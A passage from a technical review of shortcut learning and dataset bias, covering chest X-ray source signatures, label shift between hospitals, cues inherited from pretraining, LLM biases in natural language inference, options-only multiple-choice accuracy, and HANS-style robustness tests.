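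*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tests for specific cues with classifiers called "shortcut detectives". If a detective for image sharpness can separate positive from negative cases, with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the dataset has a sharpness shortcut. The study found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. A model that had learned to use sharpness on COVIDx would therefore get little information from it on the other three.

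Larger X-ray collections for other diseases can also be told apart. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) tested whether a network could identify which collection an image came from, using 100,000 images each from NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. They cropped the images to the lungs and covered the upper corners, where printed marks usually appear. The network still identified the source with an average F1 of 99.3%. It scored 99.0% when the images showed only the lungs, heart and nearby vessels, so deleting the printed marks would not prevent a model from recognising the hospital.

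Shuffling all the pixels in each cropped image destroys its shapes and textures but keeps the mix of light and dark. After shuffling, the F1 was still 62.5%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. A network shown only the outlines of organs and bones scored 88.6%, so Dack and Dai go too far when they conclude that brightness and texture produce the signature and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant.

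They did not test whether these signatures affect diagnosis. The four datasets overlap in the diseases they cover, and each has patients with and without a given disease, so a signature need not predict the label. A signature could become a shortcut if someone pooled the datasets and a disease was much more common in one than in another.

### Different labels for the same X-ray

A model can also fail at a second hospital because doctors there apply the same diagnosis differently. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that this explains more of the failures than differences between the images do. They trained networks on each of the same four collections and tested them on the others, comparing AUCs for up to 18 findings.

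The results varied greatly by finding. Networks transferred well for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (edema) and fluid around them (effusion). They did worst on "infiltration", a loosely defined term for abnormal patches in the lung, where Cohen and colleagues describe the performance between NIH and PadChest as inverted. They reason that different machines or patients cannot be the only problem, because more than half of the findings transferred well while the rest gave such variable results.

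Distinguishing covariate shift from concept shift makes the disagreement precise. Let x be an image and y its label. In covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), differs between hospitals, but any given image would get the same label at both. In concept shift, p(y | x) differs, so the same image would get a different label. A model then cannot match both hospitals' labels, even if it has learned only signs of disease.

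Cohen and colleagues have direct evidence that labels for the same images differ, a problem that improving the images would not remove. Other groups had relabelled some of the NIH images, and for pneumonia the new labels agreed with the originals at an F1 of only 10%. Two sets of new labels for opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, agreed with each other at 73%. Even within one relabelling project, three readers did not all agree about opacity in the lung's air spaces on 10% of images, or about lumps on 6%.

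The uneven results across findings are weaker evidence, because shortcuts can also be specific to one finding. An enlarged heart is easy to see, so a network can rely less on other cues. For a vague finding such as infiltration, the patient's position or a mark from a particular ward might predict the label better than anything in the lungs. Poor transfer for infiltration and good transfer for enlarged hearts would follow from either explanation.

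Different labelling cannot explain the COVID-19 results in the same way. Swapping printed text between two scans affected the models, even though it doesn't change how either hospital defines COVID-19. But shortcuts and labelling differences can both affect the same model, and a fall in accuracy between hospitals doesn't show how much each contributes. For pneumonia, researchers could separate the two by having the same radiologists relabel images from both hospitals, then measuring how much of the loss remained.

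The two explanations also lead to different advice about data. A network trained on all the collections together did better than almost every network trained on one, but Cohen and colleagues attribute this to its training data including images from the same source as the test. They advise against adapting a model to each hospital's own data, since it may only learn how that hospital labels its images. They suggest naming each output after its training data, as in "NIH Pneumonia", and showing doctors the answers of several models along with the data each was trained on.

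## Shortcuts that models bring from pretraining

In most of the experiments so far, a model learned a shortcut from one benchmark and researchers then tested the model on another. A pretrained model can also bring a shortcut to a new benchmark. The language model T0, for example, relied on SQuAD's cues even though its training excluded SQuAD. The source of such a shortcut is hard to trace because developers rarely disclose all their training data.

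### Cues that fine-tuning leaves in place

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs often used for pretraining. Dogs make up 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers left the labels unchanged, trained a network on the altered ImageNet, and adapted it to other image collections, none of which had squares in its training data. They then added a square to test pictures that the network had classified correctly and counted how many it now got wrong.

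A square can also cause mistakes by covering part of a picture, so the researchers ran the same test on networks pretrained on the unaltered ImageNet. Across the target collections, the square consistently caused more mistakes in networks that had seen it during pretraining.

A simple linear classifier shows why this can happen. It multiplies each number x in the description of a picture by a weight w and adds up the results. Training on a picture with label y changes the weights in proportion to

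(σ(w · x) − y) x

where σ(w · x) is the predicted probability of the label. Suppose one of the numbers in x is 1 if the picture has a yellow square and 0 if it doesn't. In a target dataset without squares, this number is always 0, so the change to its weight is always 0 too. The classifier keeps whatever weight it learned for the square in pretraining.

Real networks are not linear, and the effect was weaker when Salman and colleagues retrained all the layers instead of only the last one. They tried to remove the cue by adding squares to target pictures at random, regardless of label. This worked when they retrained the whole network, but only partly when they retrained only the last layer.

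Ordinary pretraining data has the same effect. A yellow circle pushes networks trained on ImageNet towards the answer "tennis ball". CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, has no tennis ball category, but yellow circles on its test pictures still changed the answers of networks pretrained on ImageNet. They did not have this effect on networks trained only on CIFAR-10. The normal CIFAR-10 test would not reveal this difference because its pictures rarely contain yellow circles.

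### Judging the hypothesis by whether it is true

Language models bring beliefs about the world to NLI. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B call a hypothesis entailed because they already believe it. They first asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. For the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", for example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas".

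The new premises should almost never entail the hypotheses, although a manual check found that 9.6% still did. The models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often for hypotheses they had labeled true as for the others (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias and attribute it to pretraining because LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained.

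On the original pairs, this habit helps when the entailed hypotheses are true and the others are not, and hurts when the reverse is true. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where the habit gives the right answer and 10.8 on pairs where it gives the wrong one. Replacing names with placeholders such as "location X" reduced this gap from 74 points to 48, so the models were partly using the names to recall facts.

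By the definitions used for other cues, attestation is predictive on a benchmark where true hypotheses are more often entailed. It is presumably close to neutral on SNLI, whose hypotheses describe strangers in photographs. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) makes use of models' habit of judging only whether the hypothesis is true. It improves their answers by first replacing the premise with one the model rates as true. Anything a true premise entails is also true, so the habit then leads to the right answer more often.

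The models in these experiments are now old, but a related problem persists in newer ones. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that most models favour either "yes" or "no" regardless of the question, which their overall accuracy hides. On average, this bias was weaker in larger models in three of four model families, including Gemma 4, but stronger in larger versions of DeepSeek-R1. A general preference for "yes" could not by itself explain attestation bias, because it would apply equally to hypotheses a model treats as true and those it doesn't.

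### A cue in the frequency of words

McKenna and colleagues also found that models more readily answer "entailment" when the hypothesis uses a more common verb phrase than the premise. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that entailed hypotheses tend to use more frequent verbs than their premises in all four NLI datasets they examined, though the size of the difference varied. The hypothesis verbs are on average only 5% more frequent in MultiNLI, but 2.4 times as frequent in Levy/Holt, the dataset that McKenna and colleagues had used.

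This cue probably comes from English itself. A specific verb such as "whisper" entails a general one such as "talk", and general verbs tend to be more common. In WordNet, a database of word meanings, Cheng and colleagues found that the general verb in such pairs is on average about three times as frequent as the specific one. Datasets built independently can therefore share the cue, and a model can learn it from ordinary text.

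Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned four language models on another dataset with the same pattern and tested them on Levy/Holt. The table gives their AUCs on pairs where the frequency cue points to the right label and on pairs where it points to the wrong one.

| Model | Cue right, before | Cue right, after | Cue wrong, before | Cue wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.653 | 0.836 | 0.572 | 0.588 |
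| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.740 | 0.852 | 0.617 | 0.625 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.735 | 0.808 | 0.650 | 0.622 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.843 | 0.853 | 0.706 | 0.697 |

Before fine-tuning, all four models scored higher on pairs where the cue works than on pairs where it misleads, and the gap grew afterwards. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning also made the models worse at reasoning against the cue, but the table hardly supports this, because scores on the pairs where it misleads changed by less than three points in either direction. Nearly all the growth came from improvement on the pairs where the cue works. The original gap may also exist partly because the other pairs are harder, since inferences from a common verb to a rare one are less usual.

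### Answering without the question

In multiple-choice benchmarks, a partial-input classifier can receive the answer options without the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 language models this way on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 college subjects) and SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects). The table shows the accuracy of six of the models on ARC and MMLU, where guessing among four options would score 25%.

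| Model | ARC (%) | ARC with reasoning (%) | MMLU (%) | MMLU with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |

The full GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting models reason before answering significantly improved their options-only accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On SuperGPQA, three models that answered without reasoning did little better with the question than without it. Reasoning widened that gap, so the models could use the question when they worked through it.

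To find out how the models chose answers without seeing the questions, the researchers read 180 reasoning traces, the text that models write before answering. Half of the traces led to right answers. In some traces, the models relied on shallow cues. One model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements, noticed what several options had in common, or tried to work out the missing question. Given "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum", one model guessed that the question was about renewable resources and chose "trees".

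On ARC, traces that contained a shallow cue had about half the odds of a right answer as traces without one, so such cues do not seem to explain most of the successes. When a model guessed at the question in its trace, the guess matched the real question in 83% of traces with a right answer and 9% of traces with a wrong one. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%.

A model's reasoning trace may not describe what produced its answer. Balepur and colleagues tested this by altering 42 items, such as by including the right answer twice. The models always either mentioned the alteration or changed their answer. This makes the traces useful evidence, but a model that had memorised an item could still write as if it were working out the question. None of the questions the models guessed matched the original word for word, but a model can remember an item without remembering its exact wording.

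### How common such items are

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used the distinction between shallow cues and inferred questions to check 12 benchmarks. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each chose an answer from the options alone and guessed the question. An item counted as having a shortcut if the answer was right but the guessed question did not match the original. A majority of the three models decided each case. *BenchMarker* also searched the web for each question together with its answer.

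| Benchmark | Source of the items | Right from options alone (%) | Right, but question not inferred (%) | Found online (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | crowd workers | 88 | 20 | 5 |
| HellaSwag | generated by a model | 84 | 14 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA | the benchmark's authors | 83 | 6 | 47 |
| ARC | student exams | 55 | 6 | 38 |
| SocialIQA | crowd workers | 52 | 23 | 0 |
| OpenBookQA | crowd workers | 51 | 21 | 4 |
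| MMLU | student exams | 49 | 9 | 45 |
| SAT (mathematics) | student exams | 38 | 21 | 24 |
| SuperGPQA | experts with a model | 27 | 10 | 6 |
| AQuA (algebra) | student exams | 22 | 20 | 17 |
| CommonsenseQA | crowd workers | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| QASC | crowd workers | 13 | 4 | 6 |

The difference is largest for TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Its options are often full sentences that repeat much of the question, so a model can probably infer the question from them and choose the only true statement.

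Even the lower figures may overstate how common shortcuts are, because they include lucky guesses. If three models guessed at random and independently, at least two would be right on 50% of items with two options, 26% with three and 4% with eight. The shares of items flagged in PIQA (two options), SocialIQA (three) and QASC (eight) are 20%, 23% and 4%, no higher than luck could produce. Real models do not guess independently, so these chance rates are only a rough guide. A better test would check whether the models beat chance on all the items whose question they failed to infer.

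Using GPT-5 to judge whether two questions match adds more uncertainty. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 82% of a validation sample, compared with the 64% agreement that would result from labelling every item free of shortcuts.

*BenchMarker* also reports how ten models did on these items when given the questions. Pooled over all benchmarks, average accuracy was about 77% both on items with a flagged shortcut and on items without one. Removing the flagged items did not change the models' ranking. But accuracy was 84.5% on all items that the three models had answered correctly from the options alone and 69.0% on the rest, so success without the question partly reflects how easy an item is.

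The equal scores do not prove that shortcuts had no effect. The unflagged group includes items whose question was easy to infer, and these are probably easier in general. They could raise that group's average enough to hide a benefit from shortcuts in the flagged group. Comparing flagged items only with unflagged items whose question the models failed to infer would reduce this problem.

### Three explanations for success on many benchmarks

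A hypothesis-only classifier from 2019 that succeeded on a second dataset was using something it had learned from the first, since its training had taught it little else about the labels. GPT-5's success on ARC, PIQA and TruthfulQA is harder to interpret. The benchmarks may share cues, the model may be good at inferring the missing question from the options and recognising false statements, or it may have memorised the test items. The table shows the options-only accuracy that each explanation predicts in three experiments.

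| Experiment | Shared cues | General ability | Memorised items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write new items by the same procedure after the model's training has ended | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Give the options similar length, style and subject matter | falls | mostly stays high | may stay high |
| Replace the facts in the options with invented ones, keeping their form | stays high | falls | falls |

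Balepur and colleagues' 2025 study includes a small example of the second experiment. One ARC item asks which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. The model had relied on a cue for this item, but one item is not enough to tell how often that happens.

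Researchers can also test for shared cues by training a small classifier on the options of one benchmark and running it on those of another, as others have done with hypotheses in NLI. A small classifier has little general knowledge and has not memorised the second benchmark, so success would be good evidence of shared cues. Failure would be weaker evidence against them, because a simple classifier may miss cues that depend on relationships between options, such as "choose the odd one out".

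The evidence on memorisation is mixed. In *BenchMarker*, models given the question averaged 85% on MMLU items found online and 75% on the others, but 76% and 78% on TruthfulQA. The web search found almost none of HellaSwag's items, yet the models answered 84% of them correctly from the options alone. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because web searches can miss datasets stored in public repositories. HellaSwag's options may also contain a cue to the right answer, since a program wrote the wrong endings and people wrote the right ones.

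*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) showed 12 newer models only the answer options from medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. Another model judged whether the result matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the 2,576 questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and the weakest model 9.3%. Models with higher reconstruction rates also tended to have higher exam scores (a correlation of 0.87). Memorisation would produce this pattern, but so would general ability, because a model that knows more medicine can better guess what a set of diagnoses has in common.

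When given the whole question, the models were on average 7.4 points more accurate on items whose questions they could reconstruct from the answer options than on other items. If a quarter of the items are reconstructable, lowering accuracy on those to the level of the rest would reduce the total score by about two points. Nananukul and Kejriwal argue that memorisation can explain correct answers only on reconstructable items, which make up at most 25.2% of all items for any model. But they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that a model might remember an answer without being able to reconstruct the question, so memorisation could account for more than two points.

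They also looked at questions that only the larger of two models from the same company answered correctly. The larger models reconstructed these questions 6.5 points less often than questions in general, which suggests that their advantage does not come from memory. But these questions are presumably harder than average, and hard questions may also be harder to reconstruct. Comparing the models on newly written questions of similar difficulty would avoid this problem.

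Removing the answer options lowered average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%, and two models specialised in medicine lost the most accuracy. Some of the drop may have occurred because the models could no longer use shortcuts, but options also help in legitimate ways. A doctor who can't recall the name of a disease may recognise it in a list, and a question that asks for the best of four treatments can have other defensible answers without the list.

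## What a score on a second dataset says about learning the task

A model's score on a second dataset does not show on its own whether the model has learned the task or relied on a shortcut, because the score also depends on how well the shortcut works in that dataset and on what else differs there. Researchers still often conclude that a model has learned the task if it does well and that it relied on a shortcut if it does badly.

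### Why a good score may mean little

Suppose a classifier works out the right answer to a share s of the examples and follows a cue on the rest. The cue points to the right label in a share t of the dataset. If the two are unrelated, then

accuracy = s + (1 − s) × t

The table compares a classifier that only follows the cue (s = 0) with one that does the task on half the examples (s = 0.5). The two labels are equally common.

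| Dataset | Cue is right (%) | Accuracy, cue only (%) | Accuracy, task on half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| Target, cue predictive | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Target, cue neutral | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Target, cue misleading | 10 | 10 | 55 |

The gap between the classifiers is the difference in s multiplied by (1 − t), so it grows from 5 points on the source to 45 points where the cue misleads. On the predictive target, a classifier that has learned only the cue scores 80%, so a score there is evidence of learning the task only to the extent that it exceeds 80%. A good score is strong evidence by itself only if the cue is neutral or misleading in the target.

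Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical dataset in which X-rays of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube to treat the collapse after diagnosing it. X-rays from a second hospital that treats patients the same way would contain the same cue, so a model that relies on tubes could do well there too. It would fail on untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis.

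### HANS and the word-overlap cue

The NLI test set HANS removes this problem for one family of cues. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed it around three rules that a model might learn instead of the task:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor."
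- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced."
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete clause or phrase within it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept."

MultiNLI's training data favors these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, out of 392,702 in total. If contradicting pairs are as rare in the test data, a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, too little for an ordinary MultiNLI test to reveal the rule. They suspect that any crowdsourced NLI dataset has the same shortage of counterexamples, in which case testing on SNLI would not expose the rule either.

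HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, which a program generated from 30 templates. In every pair, all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs. Word overlap therefore cannot separate the two halves (its AUC is 0.5), and a model that predicts entailment from overlap gets every non-entailed pair wrong. Scoring the halves separately shows whether a model follows this rule. The table gives accuracies for four models trained on MultiNLI, with ranges across the three rules HANS tests.

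| Model | MultiNLI (%) | HANS, entailed (%) | HANS, not entailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72 | 97–100 | 1–3 |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77 | 98–100 | 1–2 |
| SPINN (uses the sentence's grammatical structure) | 67 | 93–96 | 2–11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 4–16 |

BERT averaged about 55% across HANS, where always answering "entailment" would score 50%. It wrongly answered "entailment" every time a hypothesis swapped the subject and object of its premise.

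A high score on HANS does not prove that a model has learned the task either. McCoy and colleagues retrained the models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, and BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS. They also tested BERT on another group's sentences, which make comparisons such as one animal being nastier than another. On pairs where the first sentence does not entail the second, the extra training raised its accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT had learned something about word order that was useful beyond the templates, but much less than its perfect HANS score suggests.

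### Benchmarks in which the shortcut still works

The cue may still work in many of the benchmarks that researchers use to test robustness. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, start from a pattern called accuracy on the line. Across many models, those with higher accuracy on data like their training data also tend to have higher accuracy on the second dataset.

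Harmful shortcuts should disrupt this pattern. Suppose one image classifier ignores the background and scores 80% on both datasets, while a second uses both the object and the background and scores 90% on the source. The second classifier might score 86% on the target if backgrounds still predict the labels there, but only 65% if the association has reversed.

Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they examined show accuracy on the line. They conclude that these datasets are misspecified as tests of robustness to shortcuts, because the shortcuts do not change in a way that hurts the models. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* argues that in a suitable test, the non-causal associations must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the target. Few existing datasets meet this condition. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest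 looking for outside events that changed the data, such as a pandemic.

Salaudeen and colleagues note that ordinary training often achieves the highest accuracy on these benchmarks, above methods designed for debiasing. But if the shortcuts those methods remove still help on the target dataset, this result is weak evidence about whether the methods work.

Accuracy on the line also doesn't rule out that better models do worse on some examples. If switching to a better model raises accuracy by 10 points on 60% of the target and lowers it by 5 points on the other 40%, overall accuracy still rises by 4 points. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched widely used benchmarks for subsets where models with higher source accuracy do worse. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the test set.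 Such a search can pick up chance patterns, but the examples in each subset also had something recognisable in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### Other reasons for a bad score

*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on detecting faked speech, separates two causes of failure on new data. Domain shift, such as a change in recording conditions, lowers the performance of almost any model, even one that has learned the right features. Reliance on a shortcut causes selective failure. In NLI, a model with this problem would do much better on examples where the cue is right than on comparable examples where it is wrong.

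HANS shows such a gap, and McCoy and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain it. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for people too, though three linguists scored 97%. But the workers did about equally well on both labels, with 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the others, while BERT averaged 97% on entailed pairs and 12% on the others. The difficulty of the sentences therefore can't explain why BERT failed on only one of the two labels.

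The models might still be answering "entailment" to any unfamiliar template sentence. HANS alone can't rule this out, because every pair in it has complete overlap. Pairs that use HANS's vocabulary but have little overlap, such as "The doctor paid the actor" and "The lawyer danced", would test this. A model that follows the overlap rule should stop answering "entailment" on these pairs.

A low score can also come from a change in what the labels mean, as when two hospitals diagnose pneumonia differently. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained the language model OPT-30B on SNLI and tested it on several other datasets. The model scored 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would score 50%.

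PAWS is a paraphrase dataset, so its labels record whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Happy professors mentioned the lawyer" entails "Professors mentioned the lawyer" but is not a paraphrase of it. If the conversion to NLI counted such pairs as "not entailed", even a model that judged entailment perfectly would be marked wrong on them. The two sentences in a PAWS pair also share most of their words, so a model that follows the overlap rule would do badly. A low score could therefore have either cause.

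A third possibility is that the model has learned little. Boglioni and colleagues trained another language model, OLMo2-13B, on 128 MultiNLI examples, and it scored 51.3% on HANS. It scored only 61.2% on MultiNLI itself, where chance is again 50%, so the HANS result can be explained without a shortcut.

### A shortcut in the data and a shortcut in the model

A model trained on both premises and hypotheses may learn to use the premises even if the hypotheses contain strong cues. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to a person learning a task from flawed examples. Someone who never sees the premises has to rely on the cues, but the same person might learn the task properly from complete examples.

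Besides rewriting SNLI premises, they ran a second test with 300 examples of a related task, in which a model judges whether new information makes a claim more or less likely. For instance, learning that blackout curtains cover the windows weakens the claim that a concert in a dark room is taking place at night. They changed the claim to say the concert was during the day, so that the same information strengthened it.

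RoBERTa answered correctly about 75% of the time after such edits. A simple word-based model that also received all the sentences scored only 24%, so the edits had not just introduced new giveaway words.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea and applied it to ten datasets. For NLI, their test works as follows:

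1. Run a full model on ordinary pairs, and keep those it labels as entailment or contradiction.
2. Replace each premise with one from a randomly chosen other pair. The two sentences are now almost always unrelated, so the right answer is "neutral".
3. Count how often the model changes its answer. This share is called attentiveness.

Twelve models trained on MultiNLI had attentiveness scores between 47% and 82%. One of them, T5-large, kept its original answer for more than a quarter of the pairs when given a new premise unrelated to the hypothesis. On RTE, an older NLI dataset, the scores were between 97% and 100%.

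The strength of a dataset's cues did not reliably predict these results. In three question-answering datasets, models that received only part of the input beat the majority baseline by 32 to 71 points, a larger margin than on MultiNLI. Yet the full models trained on those datasets had attentiveness above 95%.

Accuracy can rise while attentiveness falls. GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of the altered MultiNLI pairs when its prompt had no worked examples, but on only 62% when it had three sets of them. Its ordinary accuracy improved with the added examples.

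A high attentiveness score does not show that a model avoids other shortcuts. Randomly paired sentences rarely share many words, so a model that judges entailment by word overlap would change its answers and score well. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which also affects their remedy of adding mismatched pairs labelled "neutral" to the training data. The added pairs raised T5-large's attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7% without changing its accuracy on MultiNLI, but the model may only have learned to recognise unrelated sentences.

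Word overlap is also a real example of the kind of cue that Feng and colleagues created artificially, one that a hypothesis-only classifier cannot find. McCoy and colleagues found it in MultiNLI because they suspected that specific cue and counted the examples for and against it.

### Words that predict the label everywhere

If a cue is useful in one dataset and useless in another, it seems natural to call it a shortcut, and to call a cue that works in every dataset genuine. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, built a procedure on this idea and tried it mainly on reviews labelled positive or negative:

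1. Find the words with the most influence on a trained model's answers. The measure uses BERT's attention scores, which indicate how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the sentence, and gives less credit to rare words.
2. Calculate each word's influence on two datasets, put both results on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract one from the other. Words with much more influence on the first dataset are suspected shortcuts there.
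3. Replace each suspect with close synonyms. If accuracy hardly changes, remove the word from the list, since it probably carries real meaning.

The third step is necessary because some words that express opinions are used mainly for one subject. "Delicious" is rare in film reviews, so the comparison between datasets groups it with "Spielberg", which expresses no opinion.

Three crowd workers judged whether each of the top 50 words determined the sentiment of its sentences. The table shows how many of the 50 they judged to be shortcuts after each step.

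| Reviews | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Restaurants and other businesses (Yelp) | 9 | 15 | 28 |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 39 | 50 | 50 |

Stability across datasets was a poor guide on its own for film reviews. Comparing them with Yelp reviews raised the number of shortcuts only from one to two, and nearly all of the improvement came from the synonyms. Stability was a better guide for kitchen product reviews, where many of the suspected shortcuts were brand names such as Pyrex and Cuisinart. These were compared with electronics reviews, which express opinions in much the same language.

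Masking the confirmed shortcuts during training changed accuracy on other review datasets by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. The masked words weren't essential, but relying on them had not lowered accuracy much.

In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) object that the procedure does not measure how much harm a shortcut causes. They also object to setting aside words that are useful in every dataset, citing Nitish Joshi, Xiang Pan and He He, who argued in a 2022 paper that a word can be necessary for the right answer without being sufficient. For example, "good" is a genuine sign of a positive review, but a model that looks only at "good" will misread "This movie is not good."

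Haraguchi and colleagues therefore look for patterns in a model's answers rather than suspicious words. They mask the words of a sentence one by one, starting with the least influential, until the model's answer changes. The words left just before the change form a pattern, such as "not" in the hypothesis leading to "contradiction". A pattern counts as a shortcut if it meets three conditions:

- It usually gives the right answer on data like the training data.
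- The model usually gives the same answer when the words occur in a second dataset.
- The model does worse on examples in the second dataset that contain the words than on that dataset as a whole.

They applied this method to a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI, with ANLI as the second dataset. When "not" appeared in an ANLI hypothesis, the model answered "contradiction" 55% of the time, and its F1 on those examples was 56 points lower than on ANLI as a whole. The method also found less familiar patterns, such as "soon" leading to "neutral".

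However, the third condition assumes that a bad score reveals a shortcut. In the test on product reviews, the method flagged "excellent" and "worst", partly because many neutral reviews contain both praise and complaints. Such reviews may be hard for any model to classify. Comparing the reviews that contain "excellent" with equally mixed reviews that don't would show whether the word itself caused the bad score.

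Gardner and colleagues, whose test for give-away words appeared earlier, take a stricter position. They argue that no single word should determine the label in a language-understanding task, because the surrounding words can always change its effect. On this view, any association between one word and the label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and positive reviews.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this fails to distinguish words that only predict the label from words that also affect it. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both predict positive reviews. Changing "The pizza was amazing" to "The movie was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

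To make this precise, he imagines reviews that are equally often about pizza and sushi and equally often positive and negative. A number α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of the association between food and opinion:

P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α) / 2

With α = 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, α would be negative, and "pizza" would predict a negative review. The meaning of "pizza" doesn't prevent this, so the association is likely to differ between datasets.

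Adjectives behave differently. Suppose 90% of positive reviews use a plain positive adjective ("was delicious") and the other 10% negate a negative one ("was not disappointing"). Positive adjectives would then be uninformative only if 90% of negative reviews also used them, in phrases like "was not delicious". Neither negation nor adjectives would predict the label only if half of all positive reviews and half of all negative ones used negation. A natural collection of reviews is unlikely to look like that, so Eisenstein concludes that identifying a harmful shortcut requires some knowledge of the task, not just an association with the label.

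A pattern that holds across datasets can still be a shortcut. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that if a shortcut has the same association with the label in every training dataset, nobody can tell from the data that it is unstable. Negation predicts contradiction in both SNLI and MultiNLI, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that "hypotheses with 'not' are contradictions" is a genuine rule. Stability is therefore stronger evidence of a genuine rule when the datasets were built more differently.

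*From Training to Deployment* (2026) describes a newer method with a similar limitation. The method measures how strongly a model responds to each feature in several datasets and flags the features whose effect varies most relative to its average. In a simple linear setting where only the shortcuts change between datasets, it identifies them exactly. If genuine features also change, for example because one hospital has older patients, it may flag those too.

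Changing the word and seeing whether the right answer changes is a more direct test, but it also needs careful interpretation. Adding "not" to a hypothesis often changes the right label, so negation is part of NLI. A model uses the shortcut when it answers "contradiction" because of "not" without checking the premise.

### Whether success on one dataset predicts success on others

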